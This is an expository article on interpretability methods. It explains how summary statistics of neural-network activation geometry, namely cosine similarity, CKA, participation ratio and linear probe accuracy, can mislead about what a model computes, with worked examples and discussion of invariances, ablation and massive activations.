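# When summary statistics of activation geometry mislead about what a neural network computes

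## Four summary numbers and the claims made with them

Removing layer 16 of the language model OLMo reduced accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026). Yet cosine similarity, a widely used measure of layer importance, ranks that layer among the least important because it barely rotates the vectors that pass through it.

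Cosine similarity, centered kernel alignment (CKA), the participation ratio and the accuracy of a linear probe are common summary statistics of activation geometry. Each is a single number that describes how a neural network's internal values lie relative to one another. Researchers rely on such numbers because a large language model produces many millions of internal values for one page of text, too many to inspect. All four are exactly defined and quick to compute. People then use them to support claims about what a network computes, but the geometry can be misleading about the computation, as it was in OLMo.

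### From a network to a matrix

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it to the next layer. A layer's activations are the list it produces for one input. A layer with d neurons produces d numbers, which form a vector that can be pictured as an arrow in d-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in that space that researchers use to represent a concept or behaviour, such as refusing a request.

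A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token position has a running vector, and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

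Here Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions. MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately, starting from h′, the sum after the attention step. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so a small addition barely changes the vector's direction.

To study a layer, researchers run n inputs through the network, record the layer's d activations for each, and stack them into an n by d matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) uses this matrix as the starting point for comparing networks. For text, researchers must also choose a token position, often the last.

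Suppose that a layer with two neurons gives these activations for four sentences:

| Sentence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The cat sleeps | 3 | 1 |
| The cat slept | 3 | −1 |
| The dog sleeps | −3 | 1 |
| The dog slept | −3 | −1 |

Call this matrix A. Neuron 1 tracks the animal, and neuron 2 tracks the tense with a third of the amplitude.

### The numbers and how to compute them

**Cosine similarity** compares two vectors. Multiply their matching entries, add up the products to get the dot product, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

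cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction), and the lengths of the vectors don't affect it. Suppose a layer receives the vector (10, 1) and returns (10, −1). The dot product is 100 − 1 = 99 and both lengths are √101, so the cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, even though the second entry has changed sign.

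People use the cosine to judge whether two tokens carry similar information, whether two directions are effectively the same, and how much a layer does. The standard score for a layer, which Hinostroza and colleagues describe, is one minus the cosine between the layer's input and its output, averaged over all tokens. It is zero for a layer that leaves every direction unchanged. Engineers who prune models, removing parts to make them smaller and faster, look for layers with low scores. *GatePrune* (2025) describes attention layers of this kind as "highly redundant".

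**Linear CKA** compares two whole matrices, X and Y, which two layers or two networks produce for the same n inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for this purpose. First subtract from each column its mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of a column of Y with a column of X, so it measures how closely a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the other rise and fall together. The bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing by the two terms in the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

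Suppose a layer B, to be compared with A, has a single neuron with values 1, 1, −1 and −1 for the four sentences. The columns already average zero. BᵀA has the entries 12 and 0, whose squares add up to 144. AᵀA has 36 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is √(36² + 4²), about 36.2, and BᵀB is 4. The CKA score is 144 / (36.2 × 4), or 0.99. Layer B holds no information about tense, but CKA stays near its maximum because tense accounts for so little of the spread in A.

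Kornblith and colleagues wanted to know whether networks with the same design learn similar activations when they start from different random weights, which layers correspond across different designs, and how much the training data matters.

**The participation ratio** describes one matrix. It is an effective dimensionality, a soft count of the directions along which activations vary. Start from the covariance matrix of the neurons. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances of the activations along d perpendicular axes, placed so that activations along different axes are uncorrelated. Then

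PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

In A the two neurons are already uncorrelated, with variances 9 and 1, so the ratio is (9 + 1)² / (81 + 1) = 100/82, or 1.22. If both variances were 1, it would be 4/2 = 2. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, explain the formula's appeal. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly D. Adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes the ratio, but it raises the matrix rank, the strict count of dimensions, by one. The ratio is used to estimate how many dimensions a layer's activations occupy. Neuroscientists also use it on brain recordings, and several groups have linked a fall in dimensionality from one processing stage to the next with categories that are easier to separate.

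**Linear probe accuracy** brings in a label from outside. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations, after the network's own training has finished. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations h and predicts that the property holds if

w · h + b > 0

A probe's accuracy is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly, ideally inputs not used to fit w and b. For present tense in A, the probe with w = (0, 1) and b = 0 classifies all four sentences correctly. If a fifth sentence, also in the present tense, had the activations (3, −0.2), the probe would misclassify it and its accuracy would fall to 80%. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) recounts that researchers have read high accuracy as a sign that the activations hold the information in an accessible form, and low accuracy as a sign that they lack it. Some have gone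 further and taken a successful probe to reveal how the network does its task.

### Changing the network and watching the output

A researcher can compute all four numbers without changing the network. Testing whether the output depends on a layer, a neuron or a direction requires an intervention, and there are two basic kinds.

Ablation removes something. The researcher can skip a whole layer, set chosen activations to zero, or set them to their average over a dataset, which keeps them closer to values that the later layers normally receive. To ablate a direction with unit vector v, one subtracts from each activation vector its component along v:

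h ← h − (h · v) v

With v = (0, 1), the vector (3, 1) becomes (3, 0), which keeps the animal and removes the tense. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting one fitted direction in this way at all 80 layers of a language model cut the number of what the paper calls derailed responses from 21 in 50 to 9 in 50. Deleting a random direction left 19 in 50, which shows that the drop to 9 did not come merely from disturbing the network. The 9 remaining cases suggest that the fitted direction carries most of the behaviour but not all of it.

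Activation patching replaces a component's activations with those from another prompt, whereas ablation deletes them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one component's activations with the saved ones, and repeat this for each component of interest. If patching a component moves the output from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. Both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, so the test isolates the landmark, whereas zeroing the component would also destroy any information it holds about language or grammar.

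The direction of the swap matters too. Copying Louvre activations into the Colosseum run shows which activations are necessary for the answer "Rome", while copying in the other direction shows which are enough to produce it. If an answer depends on two components together, corrupting either one will remove the answer, but restoring only one will not bring it back.

### Four claims and what would refute them

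Researchers cite the summary numbers in support of four kinds of claim, which differ in strength and in the evidence that would overturn them.

| Claim | Number often cited for it | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A property is present in the activations | Probe accuracy | On new inputs, probes of the stated kind do no better than chance |
| The network uses the property | Probe accuracy | The property is gone from the activations, as a freshly trained probe confirms, and the output stays the same |
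| Two networks or layers compute the same thing | CKA | Two networks give different outputs for some input; or an intervention changes the output at one layer and not at the other |
| A component is unimportant | Cosine between its input and output | Removing it lowers performance on a task that the claim covers |

A property is decodable if some probe can recover it from the activations. When a linear probe fails, the property may still be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up, and Barez and colleagues list concluding "not encoded" from low accuracy among the improper uses of probing. A claim that a property is present is therefore testable only if it names the kind of probe. A low participation ratio does not count against presence either. The ratio for A is 1.22, close to a single dimension, yet a linear probe recovers both animal and tense without error.

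A network uses a property if changing that property changes the output. Suppose the network behind A only has to name the animal, and its last layer uses only the sign of neuron 1. Tense is perfectly decodable, but setting neuron 2 to zero does not change any answer. Training a probe does not rule this out because, as Belinkov points out, the probe never involves the network's own predictions. He cites an experiment in which every training example had the same value of a linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

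Interventions give mixed evidence about whether networks use what probes find. According to Belinkov, Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations and found that high probe accuracy for a property did not necessarily mean that removing it would hurt performance much. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust activations and improved a model's handling of subject-verb agreement, so probes do sometimes find what a network uses. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examines language models' errors in medicine. Removing three of 4,096 directions cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8%, but adding those directions to the activations did not reliably change what the model did. The drop in accuracy also vanished when the directions were derived from one half of the data and tested on the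 other, so they may not have been especially important even to the classifier.

A network may still use a property even if ablating the probe's direction leaves the output unchanged. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that a new probe could still recover the property after this ablation, so the refutation in the table requires a new probe.

"Computes the same thing" can mean that two networks give the same outputs or that they reach them by the same internal steps. Klabunde and colleagues distinguish functional similarity, which concerns outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns activations, and note that neither guarantees the other. The reason is easiest to see in the two-layer linear networks that Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed in *Not all solutions are created equal*. Such a network turns an input x into hidden activations W₁x and then into the output W₂W₁x.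 Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves every output unchanged because Q⁻¹ cancels Q, but it can change the hidden activations drastically. In one of their examples, the hidden activations for a set of items form the shape of an elephant, and the network still solves its task perfectly.

The same trick works on A. If we divide neuron 1 by 3 and have the next layer multiply it by 3, the network's outputs stay the same, but CKA between the old and new activations is only 0.78. Layer B scored 0.99 despite having lost all information about tense, so CKA puts the two comparisons in the wrong order.

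Similar activations are still informative in some conditions. Braun and colleagues also showed that a network must arrange its hidden activations as the task dictates if its outputs have to withstand random disturbances of its weights. Robustness to noisy inputs and good performance on new data do not impose this constraint. Similar activations in two trained networks may therefore reflect a shared computational advantage, as well as the fact that they solve the same problem.

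The claim that a component is unimportant failed for OLMo. A layer that turns (10, 1) into (10, −1) scores only 0.02 on the relevance scale, but it determines the answer if later layers depend on the sign of the second entry. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute such failures to later layers that amplify a subtle change. Importance also varies with the task: removing block 14 of OLMo lowers accuracy by about 41% on the mathematics dataset MathInstruct and by about 1% on the programming dataset CodeAlpaca. Someone who tested only on programming would call the block dispensable, but the mathematics result refutes that claim unless it is limited to programming.

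## Choosing which changes to the activations should not count

Wherever a weight matrix W multiplies a layer's activation vector h, we can replace h with Gh and W with WG⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, without changing the network's output, since (WG⁻¹)(Gh) = Wh. Dividing a neuron's activation by 3 and multiplying it by 3 in the next layer is a special case, as is inserting Q and its inverse into a two-layer linear network.

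Multiplying the activations by G can change their geometry a great deal while the network's outputs stay the same. Suppose two inputs give the activations a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), whose cosine is 0, and let G have the rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Then Ga = (1, 0.9) and Gb = (0.9, 1). Their dot product is 1.8 and both have length √1.81, so their cosine is 1.8/1.81, or about 0.99. If the original next weights are W = (1, −1), the output is 1 for a and −1 for b. The new weights WG⁻¹ = (10, −10) give the same outputs, since 10 − 9 = 1 and 9 − 10 = −1. The network still gives the two inputs opposite outputs, although someone who saw only the cosine of 0.99 might conclude that it barely distinguishes them.

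An invariance of a score is a change to the activations that leaves the score the same. Choosing a formula for the score means choosing its invariances. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about activations is incomplete until it specifies them. At minimum, they require that a score stay the same when someone rewrites a model's weights without changing what the model computes. Otherwise, the score describes that particular set of weights and not the function the model computes.

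### Which changes an architecture allows

**Between two linear maps**, any invertible matrix G can be applied to the activations without changing the network's output, provided the second map undoes it. Attention heads in transformers allow such changes. Each head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and how much one token draws on another depends only on the dot products of queries with keys. Multiplying every key by G and every query by the transposed inverse of G leaves those dot products unchanged. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text. This allows fewer choices of G, but Yao and colleagues show that the remaining ones can still stretch some directions more than others.

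Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens. They don't dispute that the method performs well, but they object to explaining its performance by the geometry of the keys.

Far fewer changes are harmless around a ReLU, a function that replaces each neuron's value with zero if it is negative. Reordering the neurons is harmless, and so is multiplying a neuron by a positive number c, because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x). Mixing neurons before the ReLU is not harmless, because later weights cannot in general undo it. For example, if two neurons hold 1 and −1, adding them before the ReLU gives 0, while adding them after it gives 1. Braun and colleagues list two harmless changes that alter the width of the layer: duplicating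 a neuron while halving the outgoing weights of both copies, and adding neurons whose outgoing weights are zero.

All modules in a residual stream share one running vector, so the same G has to apply to everything they add to it. Any invertible G would work if the modules read the vector directly, but most models first normalise it by dividing it by a measure of its length. A rotation preserves length, so it doesn't affect the divisor. The G above multiplies the length of (1, 1) by 1.9 and that of (1, −1) by 0.1, so the division removes a different factor for each input, and no fixed weights can restore those factors. The allowed changes are therefore roughly the rotations and reflections, together with scaling the whole stream by one constant. Many models also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain after the division, which one must first merge into the next weights. Some also subtract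 the average of the entries, and the rotation has to be compatible with that step.

### How each number responds

Two more scores are useful for comparison. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the neurons in each of two layers such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average of the correlations. The Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two matrices of activations after rotating one to bring it as close as possible to the other.

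The table draws on the invariances that Yao et al. and Kornblith et al. list. For scores that compare two layers, the change applies to only one layer.

| Number | Between linear maps: any invertible G | Around a ReLU: reorder neurons, rescale each one | Normalised residual stream: rotate, scale uniformly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Can change | Can change | Fixed |
| Linear CKA | Can change | Can change | Fixed |
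| Participation ratio | Can change | Can change | Fixed |
| Procrustes distance | Can change | Can change | Fixed under rotation, changes with scale |
| CCA | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Best accuracy of a linear probe | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

The changes can be large. If activations vary equally along two axes, their participation ratio is 2. Applying the G above lowers it to 1.01, and CKA between the old and new activations is only 0.71.

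The last row of the table holds only for a probe that can use any weights. G turned the weights (1, −1) into (10, −10). Researchers often penalize large weights when training probes, and a probe trained this way may do worse on the transformed activations even though they contain the same information.

A probe's weights also transform differently from the activations, so the cosine between a probe and a direction can change. The probe w = (1, 0) is parallel to a, so their cosine is 1. After the change, a becomes (1, 0.9), and the probe must become about (5.26, −4.74) to give the same readings. Their cosine is then about 0.10.

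When the next layer adds a constant, called a bias, we can also shift every activation vector by a fixed amount and adjust the bias to cancel the shift. Adding (10, 10) to a and b gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is above 0.99. Of the numbers in the table, such a shift usually affects only the cosine, because the others subtract averages first or, in the case of the probe, include a bias.

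### The cost of ignoring too much

CCA is fixed in every column, but Kornblith and colleagues proved that this invariance can prevent a score from distinguishing between layers. Suppose layers X and Y each have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and within each layer no input's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others. Then a single invertible matrix turns all of X's activations into Y's. In two dimensions, for example, an invertible matrix can send any two vectors that don't lie on one line to any other two such vectors. A score that ignores every invertible matrix must therefore give X and Y the same similarity to any third layer. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 neurons, a trained layer and a table of random numbers would get the same similarity to that third layer.

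Similarly, a linear probe on that many neurons can fit any labels on its training inputs, so only its accuracy on new inputs is informative.

Using more inputs than neurons avoids the theorem, but Kornblith and colleagues had a second objection, which is that scale carries information. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, so stretching a layer's activations changes how the network learns. Networks trained from different random weights also tend to share their directions of greatest variance. CCA gives a direction with tiny variance as much weight as a dominant one, so two networks that share only low-variance directions can score as high as two that share only high-variance ones.

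For these reasons they recommended ignoring only rotations and uniform scaling, as CKA does. A score that also ignored separate rescaling of each neuron would ignore every invertible linear transformation, because any invertible matrix is a rotation followed by a rescaling of each axis and another rotation (counting reflections as rotations).

Rotating the activations around a ReLU generally changes what the network computes, so a similarity score should respond to rotation there. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before computing CKA makes the score respond to rotation but ignore reordering and rescaling of neurons. This corrects the earlier comparison, in which a harmlessly rescaled copy of layer A scored lower than layer B, even though B had lost the tense. After standardising, the copy scores 1 and B scores 0.71. CCA gives both a score of 1, because it averages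 over only as many dimensions as the narrower layer has. The drawback of standardising is that a neuron carrying only noise counts as much as any other.

### What training settles

Training produces one particular set of weights, and the resulting geometry is a fact about the model someone actually has. Yao and colleagues accept this objection but reply that the geometry must recur across random seeds and training runs before anyone attributes it to more than that one run. Whether it recurs depends on what the training objective rewards.

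Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked this out for a simple recommender system. Let X be a table with one row per user and one column per item. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where the rows of XA are user vectors and the rows of B are item vectors. It predicts a user's interest in an item by taking the dot product of their vectors. People often then use the cosine between two item vectors to measure how alike the items are.

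Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, and the result depends on which penalty one uses:

- With a penalty on ‖ABᵀ‖², one can replace A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ for any invertible diagonal matrix D. The predictions and the penalty stay the same, but the cosines change. If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. Other choices give very different values.
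- With a penalty on ‖XA‖² + ‖B‖², the solution is unique up to rotation, so the cosines are unique too. Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Under the first penalty, three choices of D gave very different similarities between items, although the model's predictions were the same. They suggest training on the cosine itself, or computing cosines from the rows of XABᵀ, which don't depend on D. They expect similar problems in deep networks, but their analysis covers only linear models.

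Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to the training objective. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, rescaling by D is generally ruled out because it would change some of those lengths. Normalising the vectors only after training doesn't help, because D has already changed the angles between them.

The same two penalties explain why, in Braun and colleagues' two-layer linear networks, noise in the weights constrains the hidden activations, but noise in the inputs and good generalisation don't. Input noise adds a term proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected error, and error on new data also depends on the weights only through the product W₂W₁. Inserting Q and its inverse between the two matrices does not change this product.

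Noise in the weights adds a term that grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the size of the hidden activations plus the size of the second layer's weights. Q changes this sum, which matters because larger weights amplify errors in the activations. In the earlier example, an error of 0.1 in the first activation shifts the output by 0.1 when the weights are (1, −1) and by 1 when they are (10, −10). If the sum is as small as possible, the task and the data determine the dot products between the hidden activations for different inputs, so the activations can vary only by a rotation.

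Braun and colleagues then tested how this freedom affects common comparison methods. They took random walks through the weights that solve a task perfectly and compared the networks' hidden activations along the way. Some networks were unconstrained in the sense above, and others had minimal norms.

One test used linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's. The fit depended mainly on which kinds of network were compared, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function. An unconstrained network predicted others well even when its function was different. A minimal network predicted an unconstrained one poorly even when their functions were the same, because the unconstrained network also carried parts of the input that the task didn't need. Another test used representational similarity analysis, which correlated the two networks' tables of dot products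 between activations for different inputs. The score fluctuated unpredictably if either network was unconstrained and stayed constant if both were minimal. A linear decoder fitted at the start of a walk also soon failed, although the network's output had not changed.

The network's function can also change while its hidden activations stay the same, because W₂ can change on its own, so no score computed from those activations can detect the change.

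The activations of nonlinear networks can also change without changing the networks' predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then rearranged its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted class in the training set. In other networks, they rescaled neurons, duplicated them or added idle ones in ways that preserved the output exactly. The test error of these modified networks was no higher than that of the originals before noise was added to the weights, but it rose faster as the noise increased.

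These results show that such networks are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them. The digit network, which started from small weights, arrived by itself at activations that reflected the task. Comparisons are therefore more reliable when training favours small weights and activations than when nothing is known about how the networks were trained.

### Fixing the geometry by principle

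A different approach is to choose a geometry by an explicit rule. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, did so for the last step of a language model. The model turns a text x into a vector λ(x) and has a vector γ(y) for every possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to

exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Multiplying all word vectors by an invertible matrix and all text vectors by its transposed inverse leaves every probability the same. Normalisation before this step limits which matrices a given architecture can implement. But the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it gives no reason to treat the ordinary dot product between two word vectors as the meaningful one.

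Their rule is that concepts that can vary freely of each other should be at right angles. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Park and colleagues add an assumption: for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two such concepts are uncorrelated. This leads to what they call a causal inner product, which replaces the ordinary dot product of two word vectors with

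⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of all the word vectors in the vocabulary. If someone multiplies every word vector by G, the covariance changes to match and G cancels out. The result is the same for every equivalent version of the model.

Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. Most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as pairs of languages. They also used the inner product to convert a difference between word vectors into a change to the text vector. Adding the converted male-to-female vector after "Long live the" made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but barely changed the likelihood of "King" relative to "king". This is better evidence than the right angles because it tests the predicted effect of an intervention on the output.

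The right angles may be less informative than they look. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to more than 900 related concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues against both papers that the reported structure appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. According to Yao and colleagues' summary of a critique by Golechha and colleagues, near-right angles are common in high-dimensional spaces anyway, and dividing out the covariance can produce them.

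The rule also leaves d numbers undetermined in a d-dimensional space. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 for convenience and say they have no principle for the choice. Their analysis does not cover intermediate layers.

Ordinary dot products often work reasonably well even though the loss permits many geometries. One explanation is that training reaches some of these geometries more often than others. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) shows that, in a simplified model of next-word prediction, gradient descent can lead to solutions in which independent concepts are almost at right angles under the ordinary dot product.

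Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, look for the constraint in the difficulty of the task. They consider two networks that solve the same hard task without redundant neurons. They prove that if a linear map plus a shift carries one network's activations to the other's at two adjacent layers, the individual neurons at the earlier layer must match one to one, up to rescaling. For ReLU networks, the proof uses the kink in the ReLU function. Each neuron's slope changes at the inputs where it crosses zero, and the linear map cannot remove that change, so the kinks of the two networks must coincide. A further theorem extends the match from the final layer back to earlier ones, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights.

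This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' results, because linear networks have no kinks and the ReLU networks with duplicated or idle neurons break the condition on redundancy. The important disagreement is about how close trained networks come to having no redundant neurons, which nobody has yet measured well. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that these models use most of their neurons. They propose testing this by ablating neurons or retraining with narrower layers.

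Even when the neurons match perfectly, raw CKA can be close to zero. Take two uncorrelated features with equal variance. One network has M copies of the first feature and one of the second, and the other network has the reverse. If each copy's outgoing weight is divided by M, both networks give the same output. In the formula for CKA, the numerator ‖YᵀX‖² is 2M and the denominator is M² + 1, so

CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

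The score is 1 for M = 1, 0.20 for M = 10 and 0.02 for M = 100.

Yamins and Nayebi propose converting both layers to a canonical form before comparing them, with one copy of each distinct feature at a standard scale. CKA in the example is then 1 for every M, and they prove that exact linear alignment always gives a CKA of 1 under their conditions. Applying this to a real network requires deciding which neurons count as copies, and real duplicates are rarely exact. A low raw CKA is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute different things. A raw CKA near 1 guarantees that a rotation and a uniform rescaling bring the two sets of activations close together, but only for the inputs tested.

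For transformers, the theorems single out individual neurons in the MLP modules but not individual coordinates of the residual stream. Matching two models' residual streams coordinate by coordinate can therefore fail even when their MLP neurons correspond.

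## Cosine similarity between layers, tokens and directions

In a normalised residual stream, the rotations and uniform rescalings that preserve a model's output preserve cosines too. A cosine can still mislead there, because dimensions with large values count for more than dimensions with small ones, whether or not later layers use them. (A dimension here means one coordinate of the activation vector.) Writing the cosine as a sum shows how much each dimension contributes:

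cos(u, v) = u₁v₁ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) + … + u_d v_d / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

### Tokens

Suppose a layer has 768 dimensions that vary independently across tokens, each with variance 1. One dimension has a mean of 30 and the others have a mean of 0. For two unrelated tokens, the dot product averages 30² = 900, and the squared length of each vector averages 768 + 900 = 1,668. Their cosine is therefore about 900/1,668, or 0.54, although the tokens share nothing except an offset that every token has. Subtracting the average activation vector from each token's vector (centring) brings the cosine to about 0, with a typical deviation of 1/√768, or 0.04.

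Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found such dimensions in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four early transformers with 12 layers and 768 dimensions each. Ethayarajh (2019) had reported that almost any two words have a cosine near 1 in GPT-2's last layer, which suggested that the activations crowd into a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and measured how much each dimension contributed to the average cosine. Three dimensions contributed 97% of the average in GPT-2's last layer, and a single dimension contributed about 99% in two layers of XLNet. In XLNet's last layer, the leading dimension had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

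A shared offset raises every cosine but need not change which pairs are most similar. In the last layers of XLNet and GPT-2, however, a few dimensions largely determined which tokens looked similar. Researchers tested this by recomputing the cosines without the leading dimensions and checking how well the new values predicted the old ones. After they removed one dimension from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained 82% of the variance after one dimension was removed and 23% after three were removed.

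Centring removes an offset but doesn't reduce a large variance. Suppose the special dimension in the example is +30 for half of the tokens and −30 for the other half. Its mean is already 0, so centring has no effect. Two tokens have a cosine of about 0.54 if they have the same sign in this dimension and about −0.54 if they don't. Standardising, which also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, gives this dimension the same weight as any other.

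Both situations occurred in the four models. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity. Centring improved the match in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary greatly. Standardising improved the match there too. After standardising, the last layers matched the human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better, which contradicts an earlier conclusion from raw cosines that the last layers lose information about word meaning.

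They then set each dimension to zero in turn in the last four layers and measured how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated the cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT, where dominant dimensions often mattered more than ordinary ones, but their effect was still much smaller than their share of the cosine would suggest. Many dominant dimensions responded to full stops or to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11, tokens in the first position had an average cosine above 0.99 with one another in both GPT-2 and RoBERTa, compared with 0.62 (GPT-2) and 0.56 (RoBERTa) for tokens elsewhere.

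Each dimension's contribution to the cosine depends on the choice of axes, although the cosine itself does not. A rotation could spread a dominant dimension evenly over all 768 coordinates, making every contribution look small. Checking the contributions works because extreme values in trained transformers tend to lie on single axes. Removing the leading principal components, the directions of greatest variance, avoids this dependence on axes. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven components, which generally helped but failed in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. The result depended heavily on how many components they removed.

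### Dominant dimensions in recent models

Researchers now call the most extreme values massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They appear in a few dimensions, on a few tokens and only in the middle layers. One or two early modules add them to the residual stream, and modules near the end cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the fourth of the 64 attention and MLP modules adds the values and the 62nd removes them. The modules in between contribute two or three orders of magnitude less to those dimensions.

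On the affected tokens, the activation vector therefore keeps nearly the same direction from layer to layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the vector also barely changes across inputs from different tasks. Such tokens distort cosine similarity most when researchers average the vectors of all tokens in a text before taking the cosine, because one enormous vector then dominates the average. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which averaging gave a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any two words, including random pairs. Leaving out the first token position fixed the problem. Taking a cosine for each token and then averaging the cosines is safer, because an extreme token then has the same weight as any other.

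*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a largest activation of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model. But Sun and colleagues include Llama-3-8B among the models with massive activations. The two studies may have measured different tokens, which matters when the extreme values occur on very few of them. Anyone relying on a cosine should therefore check the tokens they used.

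Researchers disagree about whether these extreme values serve a purpose. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the answer. Training recreated the extreme values inside that channel, which the paper takes as evidence that they have a function. Sun and colleagues propose that, after normalisation, the affected tokens supply almost constant vectors, which the model can use like extra parameters. But they found that a different normalisation scheme suppresses the extreme values without harming language modelling. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that removing the extreme values from a trained model can reduce its quality, and that one group trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers by changing the optimiser.

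These findings are compatible if a trained model comes to depend on values that a differently trained model would not need. Design choices also affect how large these values are. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding a gate, a learned factor that scales a signal inside attention, cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125. It is therefore reasonable to leave a dominant dimension out of a similarity score when that dimension hides the comparison of interest, but doing so is not evidence that the model can work without it.

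### Layers

Each layer adds an update f(x) to its input x in the residual stream, so its output is x + f(x). A cosine near 1 between x and x + f(x) usually means that f(x) is small compared with x or points the same way. If the layer is removed, the next one receives a vector with almost the same direction as before, so one might infer that the model's answer should hardly change. *GatePrune* uses this reasoning to justify pruning attention modules rather than MLPs.

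Hinostroza and colleagues proved that there is no limit to how badly this inference can fail. Because their score is one minus the cosine, a low score means that the layer barely turns its input. Take any dataset of distinct inputs with class labels, and any ε > 0, however small. They show that there is a transformer that

- classifies every input correctly,
- has a middle layer whose score is ε, the lowest of all its layers, and
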